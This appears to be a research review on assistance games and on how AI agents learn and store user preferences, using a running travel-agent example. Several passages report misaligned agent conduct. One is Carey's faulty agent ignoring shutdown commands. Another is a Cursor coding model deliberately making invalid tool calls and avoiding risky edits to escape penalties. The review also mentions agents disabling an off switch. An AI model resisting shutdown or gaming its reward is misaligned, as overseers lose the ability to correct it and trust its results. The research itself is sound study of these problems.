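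Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, E[π′] is the average of π′, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone who can tell good actions from bad. The second is the value her overrides would lose if they were unrelated to the action's value. The agent therefore has more reason to wait for her decision when it is more uncertain, and less when her judgement is more erratic.

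Sometimes the agent should not defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent that wrongly believes it understands its principal would deny her an off switch too.

Designers cannot solve this by making agents doubt everything, because an agent with no idea what Ana wants cannot choose a sensible flight to propose. In the paper's simulations, the person gained most when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra doubt did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from.

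The model also covers a single decision in which the person's choice is the agent's only source of information. An agent with access to Ana's inbox has other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

### When the agent's model of the person is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a longer relationship in which the person gives an order each round and the agent decides whether to follow it. The paper compared an agent that always obeys with one that infers the person's preferences from all her orders so far and acts on its estimate. If she sometimes gives a bad order and the agent's model of her is correct, the second agent does better on average. Always obeying is best only if she never makes a mistake. As the second agent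 learns, it obeys less often and eventually follows an order only when the order is the best choice.

This is a good argument for letting an agent use its judgement, but only if its model of what the person cares about is correct. Suppose Ana's agent assumes that she cares only about price and travel time. She tells it to book a flight that is slower and more expensive than another, because a colleague will be on it. No weighting of price and time can explain that order, so the agent concludes that she made a mistake and books the other flight. In simulations with ten relevant features, agents whose models left out some of them obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than an agent that always obeyed. Agents whose models included irrelevant features as well obeyed more than they needed to, but still learned to do as well as possible.

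Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether an agent's model of a person's preferences is missing features. The agent obeys for the first several rounds and checks, for each order separately, whether any set of preferences in its model could explain it. If the agent often finds none, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen long-run results when none were missing. They conclude that agents should err on the side of obedience while their models of people remain unreliable.

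An agent can also have the right list of possible goals but start out too sure of the wrong one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and an agent building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. Placing a block at the side is therefore only twice as likely if she wants the first shape as if she wants the other. If the agent's belief in the first shape was b, her move raises it to at most 2b/(1 + b). A belief of 30% rises to 46%, so the agent still considers the other shape more likely and finishes it. If the agent starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move of hers can stop it in time.

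The cause is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes she acts as if alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have the agent assume that she chose her move knowing how an observer would interpret it. Someone who wanted the other shape would have done better to put the block on top, where nobody could misread it, so the agent can infer from a block at the side that she wants the first shape. They prove that, in a limited class of games, an agent that reasons this way identifies the goal in one step. Earlier critics worried that such an agent would misinterpret a person who was not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it would at least respond more strongly to what she does.

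*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes the more basic criticism that the argument from uncertainty fails if the agent's uncertainty does not cover the programmers' mistake. In Carey's example, the agent chooses between an action worth 2 − 52θ to the person and another worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first action is slightly better if θ is 0, when it is worth 2, and disastrous if θ is 1, when it is worth −50. In one case in ten, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty agent calculates that the first action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action either way and ignores whatever the person recommends. The disaster happens 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the person can expect about −1.05, so she would do better without the agent.

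Letting her tell the agent to shut down does not help, because the faulty agent expects to gain by ignoring the command. Carey then makes the agent shut down on command regardless of what it calculates. Her expected value is then 0.9, but only if the agent cannot avoid the states where the command works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound agent shut itself down. A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have received works if avoiding the command leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the command leaves it slightly better off.

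Carey's example shows that the off-switch theorem protects the person only if the designers have specified the rest of the agent correctly, yet a person mostly needs an off switch when the designers have made a mistake. Carey put the error in the example deliberately, so it does not show how often real systems would fail. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and thinks they could feasibly build one into an agent that learns values. For Ana, this might be a stop button that ordinary software enforces, whatever the model has inferred about her.

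### How an agent's knowledge of Ana goes out of date

The next example is an illustration with invented numbers. Ana's agent starts by giving 50% to the hypothesis that she values convenience over price. She then picks a direct flight over a cheaper one with a change. She would do this with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false, since even a thrifty traveller sometimes takes the direct flight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

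0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%.

If Ana's priority never changes, the agent can keep this figure until it sees more evidence. Now suppose that her priority may flip, in either direction, with probability 5% before each trip. If the agent's belief is p, before the next trip it becomes

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.9(p − 0.5).

Each trip without a signal moves the agent's belief a tenth of the remaining distance toward 50%, so after ten such trips it has fallen to about 58%.

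The difference can change what the agent should do. At 73%, booking the non-refundable flight from the off-switch example without asking is worth about €16 on average. At 58%, it is worth about −€7, and the average value turns negative from the sixth trip. The agent has not made a mistake in the meantime, and Ana's wishes may not have changed. Its actions may therefore still match them, but it has much less reason to assume so.

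An agent that assumes fixed preferences also takes longer to correct. Suppose Ana chooses the direct flight ten times in a row, then changes her mind and starts choosing cheap ones. After the ten direct flights, an agent that assumes her priority never changes puts the odds that she values convenience at about 18,000 to 1. It needs eight cheap choices before it considers the opposite more likely. An agent that allows a 5% chance of change before each trip never becomes more than 97% sure and needs only two cheap choices.

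The evidence goes out of date more slowly when Ana's priority is less likely to change. If the chance of change were 1% per trip instead of 5%, the belief after ten silent trips would be about 69%, and Ana could reasonably leave her agent alone for much longer. If the chance were zero, the agent could learn her priority once and rely on it indefinitely. The calculation assumes that her silence is uninformative. If she read every confirmation and would have objected to a bad one, ten trips without a complaint would be evidence that the agent had got it right.

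### A principal who is still learning what she likes

In the models so far, Ana knows what she wants and the agent doesn't. But often she has to find out by trying things, such as an evening flight and a hotel, before she can decide whether that beats an early start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) models this as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. In the paper's version, the person asks for an arm, the agent pulls that arm or a different one, and the person sees the reward. The agent sees only what she asked for and which arm it pulled. The paper measures failure by regret, the total reward lost by not always pulling the best arm.

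An agent can easily help a person who knows which option is best but sometimes asks for another by mistake. It can choose the option she has asked for most often, and the expected total regret stays finite however long they continue. A person who is still learning may stop asking for a good option after early bad luck with it. An agent that copies her most frequent request can then keep them both on a worse option forever.

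The agent can avoid this if she requests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm. It tries every arm from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most. These trials give her the experience she lacks, and the agent uses her requests to infer what she has learned. The average regret per round falls to zero. Ana's agent would occasionally book an unfamiliar kind of trip and then follow her later requests.

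People who learn better alone are not always easier to help. Suppose someone repeats a choice after a good result and switches at random after a bad one. Alone, she never settles on the best option, because one bad result is enough to make her switch. For example, she leaves a good hotel after a single bad night. But when each result is simply good or bad, an agent that knows her strategy can tell from her next request which kind the last result was. The agent can therefore learn as if it saw the results itself, and the pair can do as well as the best possible learner.

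Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations of 50 rounds with four arms, where each pull earned one point or nothing. The table shows how many points the agent's help added or removed on average, first when the agent had the right model of how the person learned, and then when it assumed that she already knew what she wanted and only made occasional mistakes.

| How the simulated person chooses | Change with the right model | Change if the agent assumes she knows what she wants |
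|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with one random choice in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a good result, switch after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favour good and little-tried options, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The person who switched after every bad result gained most from the agent's help. Her regret with help was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. The best learner, who had little to gain, did slightly worse with help. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the approximate method they used to train the agent, since in principle the agent could have just copied her. When the agent assumed that the person already knew what she wanted, its help was worse than none for four of the five people.

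How well the principal and agent can do together depends on how much her requests reveal. If the agent picks a wrong arm with probability at most f, her requests must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which of the N arms is best. With four arms and an error rate of 5%, that is 0.9 bits. No algorithm can achieve that error rate with less information. Across the strategies in the simulations, regret tended to be lower when requests were more informative (correlation −0.82).

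Switching after a bad result is less attractive when the agent cannot intercept the person's request, because she then gets the option she chose partly to send a signal. The people in these experiments were also simple programs, and Chan and colleagues do not claim to know how real people learn. But the results suggest that an agent can mistake experimentation for a settled preference, and that a wrong model of the person can make its help harmful.

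### Guarantees when preferences change

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person always wants the same thing. In each of T rounds, she learns her preference for that round and takes an action. The agent sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1. For example, Ana might care most about sleep on one trip and price on the next, and show it only by how she phrases her request.

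At first, neither knows how the other will behave, so they have to develop a shared code while they work. The person's policy determines which action she takes for each preference, and the agent's policy determines how it responds to each of her actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure the pair's performance by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward the pair actually earned).

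The number α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the best result counts as success. A fixed pair of policies can still serve changing preferences, because the person's action may differ each time while the code stays the same.

The main theorem gives learning algorithms for both sides with α = 1 − 1/e, about 63%. Their regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the number of actions. This is slower than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned. If the two agree beforehand on how she will announce a change of code through a series of actions, the regret grows only with √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 under the first guarantee and 0.01 under the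 second.

If Ana makes only a few kinds of request but could have many different preferences, the agent has to choose a few responses that together suit as many of those preferences as possible. This task includes a well-known covering problem as a special case, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible result unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

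The guarantee relies on the person's algorithm changing her code rarely and the agent's algorithm adapting quickly when it does. She also takes an action in every round, so the theorem does not cover an agent that learned her wishes once and then worked without her. Two other assumptions are also demanding. A real person would have to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, and the agent would have to see the reward after every round, whereas Ana's agent rarely learns how satisfied she was.

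The person's preferences may change in any way, provided that the whole sequence is fixed before the first round. If the preferences can respond to what the person and the agent have done, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the regret can grow in proportion to T, in which case the average shortfall never disappears. In their proof, the agent succeeds only if it identifies the person's preference exactly, and the person has one fewer signal than preferences. An opponent who knows the history of play chooses each new preference as the one the two are least likely to communicate successfully, so their success rate is at most one half.

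With three preferences and two signals, the best fixed code would have succeeded at least two-thirds of the time, so the pair scores at least a sixth of a point per round less than that code would have. With 100 preferences and 99 signals, the best code would have succeeded at least 99% of the time, so the learners fall short of even the 63% standard.

Ana doesn't form her preferences to make her agent fail, so this worst case is a poor guide to how the agent would normally perform. But her preferences can change in response to what the agent does. If the agent books her direct flights for a few months, she may become less willing to change planes. In that case, the theorem for sequences fixed in advance no longer applies.

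## The signals people give, and what can be learned from them

To infer Ana's wishes from her behavior, her agent has to decide which of her actions are evidence, and of what. An instruction is the most deliberate signal she can give, but she may not think of her mouse movements or her silence as signals. Most data on how often people give each kind of signal come from programmers, because coding tools keep detailed logs, so the frequencies may differ for someone who delegates travel and email.

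### Signals given on purpose

An instruction shows what a person knew they wanted when they wrote it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to the agent's work. They found 16,118, and human checkers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. An unclear or incomplete instruction was one cause of about 15% of the episodes. In one, a developer asked for pagination and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. But in 38% of episodes, the agent broke a constraint the developer had stated. Clearer wording would have helped with the pagination, but it does little when an agent has read a rule and not followed it.

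An agent can often learn more from a correction than from the original instruction, because by then the person has seen a result. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In the sessions with Claude Code, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The most common type of user in the dataset had a stable goal and corrected the agent's work in detail, so less exacting people might object less often.

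An agent can also mistake new information for a correction. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a written rubric to tell them apart. Under the rubric, a user pushes back if she says the agent got something wrong, stops it, or changes course because of what it did, but not if she only gives the next step or adds something the agent could not have known. If Ana writes that a colleague will join her for dinner in Lyon, the agent should change the reservation but not conclude that booking a table for one was a mistake.

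Ratings are much rarer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up, and say that these users often hold extreme opinions. Ratings also don't include reasons. If Ana gave the Lyon booking a thumbs-down, she could be objecting to the hour, the airline or the price.

When Ana approves an action, she shows that she permits it now, but not necessarily that she likes it or wants it next time. A refusal shows that something about the proposal was wrong, but not what. If she approves almost everything, each approval carries little information. The coding data are similarly ambiguous. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote virtually everything they committed, and 56% in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have done better work in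 the first case, or that the developers may have checked it less.

Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. An interruption shows that the person was watching and did not want to wait for the agent to finish. It shows little else unless the person gives a reason. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, for example, some people interrupted because they had changed the requirements.

### From an edit to a learning signal

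People usually edit an agent's work because they need the result, not to teach the agent. *SWE-Touch* (2026), which analyses data from *SWE-chat*, finds that 59% of sessions contain code changes attributed to the user. An edit is unusually informative because it shows the agent what the person would rather have had. Developers also left out almost 30% of the code that agents produced, but deletions are less informative because they show that something was unwanted without showing what should replace it.

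Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out the procedure that later work builds on:

1. The agent receives a context x, which includes the request and anything else it can see, and writes a draft y.
2. The user revises the draft to y′. If she changes nothing, y′ is the same as y.
3. Software computes the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns y into y′. This is the cost of the draft.
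4. The agent uses x, y and y′ to write later drafts that need less editing.

Suppose Ana's agent confirms a meeting with her client in Lyon and she revises the email before it goes out:

- Draft: "Dear Mr Moreau, I am pleased to confirm our meeting on Tuesday."
- Revision: "Hi Luc, confirming our meeting on Tuesday."

The edit distance in whole words is 8, from three substitutions and five deletions. Dividing this by the draft's 12 words gives a normalized distance of 0.67.

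Gao and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged. If the user edits a draft by more than a small threshold, the model writes a description of a preference that would explain the edit, such as "informal, short". Before the next draft, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past contexts and combines them. It looks for similar contexts because preferences depend on context, and Ana's informality with Luc should not carry over to a letter to the tax office. In tests of 200 rounds each on emails and summaries, this method required less editing than the alternatives. However, GPT-4 played the user, with hidden preferences that the researchers had written.

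Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, retrain the model instead. They point out that each edit can provide three kinds of training signal:

- **Imitation:** the model learns to write Ana's version when it sees the same request.
- **Preference pairs:** the model learns that her version is better than the draft.
- **Reward:** a second model learns to predict the cost of a draft, and the agent's model learns to write drafts with a low predicted cost.

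For preference pairs, they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over all edits:

log σ( β log[π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model being trained assigns to text y in context x, and π_ref is the same probability before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference. The quantity rises when training raises the probability of Ana's version by a larger factor than that of the draft.

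The methods require different things of the person who edits. Misra and colleagues prove that if she has a probability of at least γ of turning any draft into the ideal one, her edits close at least a fraction γ of the gap between the agent's writing and the ideal. A model trained to imitate her edits may still reproduce the rest of the gap. If Ana is in a hurry and fixes only the greeting, for example, the model also learns the stiff phrase she left in. Training on preference pairs requires only that her version be better than the draft, but the data must then cover the possible answers well enough to compare them.

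To test this, Misra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on edits by two simulated users, one who edited for every hidden preference and one who edited for only some. The table shows the average cost over 200 later rounds, all with the thorough user, so lower is better.

| Training method | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits |
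|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitation | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preference pairs | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both in one training run | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Several models, with a choice among them during use | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

As the theory predicts, imitation improved summaries greatly when edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. Preference pairs worked better for emails, but with thorough edits they produced worse summaries than no training. The two combined methods avoided the worst failures. Misra and colleagues did not test the reward method, which they found hard to implement, and they leave a study with human users to future work.

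Edit distance measures how much text a person changed, which can differ greatly from how much the change mattered. If Ana had altered only "Tuesday" to "Thursday", the edit distance would have been 1/12, or about 0.08, although the error could have sent her client to a meeting on the wrong day. If Luc had only just moved the meeting, the same edit would not reflect the quality of the draft.

### Complaints and rephrased requests

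A user who rephrases a question usually shows that the first answer fell short, but not how. The user may also think the question was badly worded. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied rephrasing along with three other negative responses: pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer lacked. They call all four implicit because nobody requested the feedback, although a user who points out an error does so on purpose.

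One study used two large collections of chatbot conversations: WildChat, whose users received free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS, whose users came mainly to compare models. The researchers annotated 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' messages in later turns, though praise was rare. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every turn, it detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

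Praise can also be a poor guide. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read some of them, they found users praising models for answering inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to ignore its safety rules. A model trained only to earn praise would therefore learn to answer some requests it should refuse.

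The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 requests, and two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, learned to imitate them. In one version, GPT-4o-mini also received the original answer and the user's complaint. The table gives the results with WildChat on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

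| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Mistral improved mostly because it learned from a stronger model. Using the complaint improved results on the short questions and worsened them on the longer ones. With LMSYS, it again lowered both WildBench scores, while on MT-Bench it helped only Vicuna. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer tasks may be too hard for this kind of training to help. They also suggest that detailed requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests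 less closely. If so, the same training could help Ana's agent with "find me something for Lyon" and hurt its performance with a full itinerary.

Wang and colleagues got better results by using the disliked answer as an example of what to avoid. They started from 88,920 WildChat conversations. GPT-4 had labelled 12% of these as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. Their method, DRIFT, takes an answer that displeased the user, has the current model write a new one given the complaint, and trains the model by DPO to prefer the new answer. It then repeats the process with the improved model.

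After two rounds, the WildBench score of a model with 7 billion parameters had risen from 48.7 to 51.7. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, its win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after a correction for answer length, so longer answers may explain part of the gain. A competing method that learned from answers that had satisfied users lowered the WildBench score to 37.9.

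This suggests that dissatisfaction is useful when a model compares a bad answer with a new one, but the two studies used different models and training methods, so they do not isolate the reason. DRIFT also assumes that the new answer is better, without confirmation from the user who complained.

### Mouse and gaze

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested signals that people give without writing anything. They recorded the mouse movements and, with ordinary webcams, the gaze of 59 paid online workers who asked language models 1,336 questions about topics from Wikipedia. For 695 of the questions, the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better. A system given only the text predicted the choice about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%.

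The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than that, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test data. Before this selection, accuracy was 61%.

Workers tended to read further into an answer they liked. Their mouse movements matched their reading closely in long answers, which they had to scroll, but only weakly in short ones, so mouse movements may be a poor guide to how Ana reads a two-line email. She might also read a long email to the end because it confused her rather than because she liked it. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer, so they probably read more carefully than she would.

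### What silence means

Ana may say nothing about an email because it was fine, because she never read it, or because she no longer expects her objections to make a difference. Designers have treated silence in opposite ways. Gao and colleagues count a draft that the user leaves almost unedited as confirmation that the agent understood her preference. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, part of the documentation for a reinforcement-learning system, describes a code-completion tool that records a rejection if the user doesn't accept a suggestion within ten seconds, even if she is still thinking about it.

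Silence is informative only if the person would have objected to something bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the agent's emails suit Ana, that she never objects to a good one, and that she objects to four in five of the bad ones she reads. If she reads them all, the probability that an email was good, given that she said nothing, is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 92%.

If she reads only one in five, silence raises the probability from 70% to 74%. If she has given up objecting, it stays at 70%. An agent that doesn't know how much she reads cannot tell these cases apart.

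In 91% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues identified, the conversation log did not show whether anyone had resolved the problem. The developer may have been satisfied with the next attempt, fixed the code alone or abandoned the task. Developers are more likely to object when an agent breaks a rule than when it makes a small error they can fix themselves, so small errors look rarer in logs than they are. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a further 30% of sessions had ended in unrecorded failure, the average success score in their data would fall from 73 to 51 out of 100.

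A model can even learn to avoid getting feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. The system originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool. The model learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

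### Can implicit signals replace explicit ones?

The best argument for replacing explicit signals is that people seldom rate anything, but they edit and rephrase all the time. Cursor compared versions of its agent and reported that, after retraining, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Chang and colleagues trained eight small models on preferences predicted from text and mouse movements. A language model rated the resulting answers 0.35 points higher than before on a ten-point scale, compared with a gain of 0.11 after training on the preferences that the workers had stated.

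That comparison favours the predictions, because they came with confidence levels that the training method could use, and the stated preferences did not. The system had also learned what mouse movements meant from the workers' stated preferences. Similarly, the method that labelled the DRIFT conversations had learned to recognise dissatisfaction from conversations that users had rated. In both cases, implicit signals provided information where nobody had given explicit feedback, but researchers needed some explicit feedback to interpret the signals.

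Implicit signals are also a poor way to set permissions. Ana might never object to the hotels her agent chooses, but this would not authorise it to pay with her personal card. She can state a rule such as "ask before accepting any invitation" in one sentence, while an agent that had to infer it from her reactions would first have to accept some invitations she didn't want.

Of the 1,504 problems in coding sessions that were visibly resolved, 91% required the developer to object, and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. But Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer had objected at some point, so their data would miss those that agents fixed before anyone complained.

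### Consent, and whose preferences a model learns

Someone who gives an implicit signal may not know that anyone is using it. The workers in the mouse and gaze study had agreed to be recorded, but Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people without consent. Liu and colleagues warn that training on conversations can expose private information. Ana's edits would also reveal details about her clients, who have not agreed to this. Her agreement to let an agent read her email may not cover every conclusion it draws, such as the guesses about wealth that Priyanshu and colleagues observed. If she knew that lingering over a draft counted as approval, she might change how she reads, which would change what the signal means.

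Developers can use the same signals to improve a model for everyone or to fit it to one person. Misra and colleagues allow for both, depending on whether the edits come from many people or from one. If Ana prefers "Hi Luc" and most users prefer "Dear Mr Moreau", a model trained on everyone's edits will probably suit her less well, even if it reduces editing on average. Cursor is exploring an option between the two, adapting its model to particular organisations.

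Retraining a model to fit one person takes a lot of data. Misra and colleagues used 10,000 edited emails. At five a day, 250 days a year, Ana would need eight years to produce that many. Gao and colleagues say that retraining a separate model for each of millions of users would also be expensive and could undo safety properties that developers had tested. They instead use written descriptions of a user's preferences, which can start from a single edit and which Ana can read. If she finds "informal, short" and changes it to "informal with Luc only", she has replaced the agent's guess with an explicit instruction.

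## How feedback carries over from one task to the next

When Ana changes her agent's note from "informal, short" to "informal with Luc only", she expects the agent to follow the new note in its next email to Luc, which may be weeks away. By default, a language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, as *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out, so the system has to store the correction somewhere.

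### Where a system can keep a correction

| Place | How the correction gets in | How it reaches the model later | How Ana can check or change it | How it disappears | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Ana types it | The model reads it with the rest of the conversation | She rereads the conversation and adds a message | The session ends, or a summary omits it | At once |
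| Written instruction file | Ana or the agent adds a line | The software loads the whole file every time | She edits the text | Someone deletes the line | The next time the software loads the file |
| Searchable memory | Software stores her messages, or facts it extracts from them | A search returns the entries most similar to the new request | She can edit entries if the product lists them, but can't easily predict which ones a search will return | Someone deletes the entry, or no search finds it | As soon as a search finds it |
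| Summarised profile | A model condenses many sessions into a description of her | The software loads the description | She edits the text, though the next rewrite may undo her edit | A rewrite drops it | After the next rewrite |
| Model weights | The developer trains the model on corrections | It needs no retrieval, because it affects how the model answers | She can only observe how the agent behaves | The developer retrains the model or restores an older version | After the next release, which takes hours at best |

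According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), system prompts that users have extracted suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually load a fixed set of notes about the user at the start of each conversation. The model then has these notes even when they have nothing to do with the request.

A system that summarises needs a threshold for how much evidence justifies a line in the profile. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, built profiles from more than a million social-media events. They counted one point for an explicit action that supported a preference, such as a like, and half a point for an implicit one. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term interest needed three. They chose these thresholds by trial on their own data. One clear sentence from Ana is better evidence than many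 likes, and her agent could not wait for twenty remarks about early flights.

Training can also lose much of what a correction contained. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of a written comment they preserve. Some train the model on the request, the full criticism and the revised answer. Others reduce the criticism to a single number, which cannot record a detail such as "with Luc only".

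### How far a correction should reach

A correction usually concerns one case, and the agent has to guess which other cases it covers. When Ana says "Nothing before seven, please" about a flight, she might also mean trains and video calls, or only trips that start in Madrid. She will have to repeat herself if the agent interprets the remark too narrowly, but if it interprets the remark too broadly, it will apply it to decisions she never had in mind.

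*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that organises university seminars. In one example, a professor asks to speak over Zoom. No existing rule covers this, so the agent asks the organiser, who types "Zoom is allowed". The agent accepts the professor's request and adds a standing rule that allows Zoom for any speaker who asks, so the next such request won't reach the organiser. He may have wanted that, or he may have been making an exception for one professor. He can read and edit the rule, but if it covers more than he meant, he has to notice that before he can correct it.

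When feedback is trained into a model's weights, the model can also apply it to requests where it is irrelevant. *RLVF* (2024) tested 100 pieces of verbal feedback and found that existing training methods caused this problem. The paper's own method greatly reduced it, but made models slightly worse at following the feedback where it did apply.

Written notes can be more precise. In a worked example in *MindMemOS* (2026), the system receives a correction about how to help a user explain her social plans to her friends. It stores the correction as a note beginning "When helping the user explain" and leaves its general record of her preferences unchanged. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea systematically. A separate model reads the correction alongside the recent conversation and decides whether it should last beyond the current task. It stores only lasting corrections,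 as rules that state the behaviour the user wants, where it applies, and any conditions or exceptions. A rule stays inactive while its meaning is unclear.

### From "this time" to every time

Suppose that in May a hotel in Lyon rejects Ana's company card. She tells the agent, "use my personal card this time, I'll claim it back". The example comes from Long and Chilton, who warn that repeated acceptance can turn such a workaround into a routine. In a system with loose notes, it could happen like this:

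1. The software extracts a short memory from the conversation, "Ana can pay with her personal card", and loses "this time".
2. At the next booking, a search finds the note and the agent proposes the personal card. Ana is between meetings and approves.
3. The same thing happens on two more trips. When the software next rewrites her profile, it records that Ana pays for travel with her personal card.
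4. The agent stops asking. The company card has worked since late May, but nobody told the agent, and Ana spends the summer lending money to her employer.

The three approvals may be weak evidence of a preference, because the agent prompted them and busy people often accept whatever an agent proposes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent starts with a 10% belief that Ana prefers her own card. If it assumes she would approve 90% of the time with that preference and 20% of the time without it, three approvals raise its belief to 91%. But if she would actually approve 80% of the time without the preference, they should raise it only to 14%.

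Ana might prefer her own card, perhaps because it earns her air miles, and would then find it tiresome to be asked about it at every booking. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent ask only once the reason for the exception no longer applies: "The company account is available again. Switch back?" The agent can ask this only if the system recorded why Ana made the exception.

### What a stored preference needs to record

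A stored preference needs to include its content, scope, source and expiry. Ana's exception might look like this with and without them.

| Attribute | Loose note | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Ana can pay with her personal card | Pay with Ana's personal card; she will claim the money back |
| Scope | Missing | This hotel booking in Lyon, because the hotel rejected the company card |
| Source | Missing | Ana's message of 12 May, after the agent reported the failed payment |
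| Expiry | Missing | Once this booking is paid; then return to the company card |

With the full entry, the agent uses the company card for the next trip and has to ask if that card fails again. The recorded source also helps the agent interpret later approvals, because "the agent proposed this and Ana accepted" is weaker evidence than "Ana asked for this". *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) observes that memory systems for personal agents generally store facts and preferences without recording who introduced them, whether the other party accepted them or where they apply.

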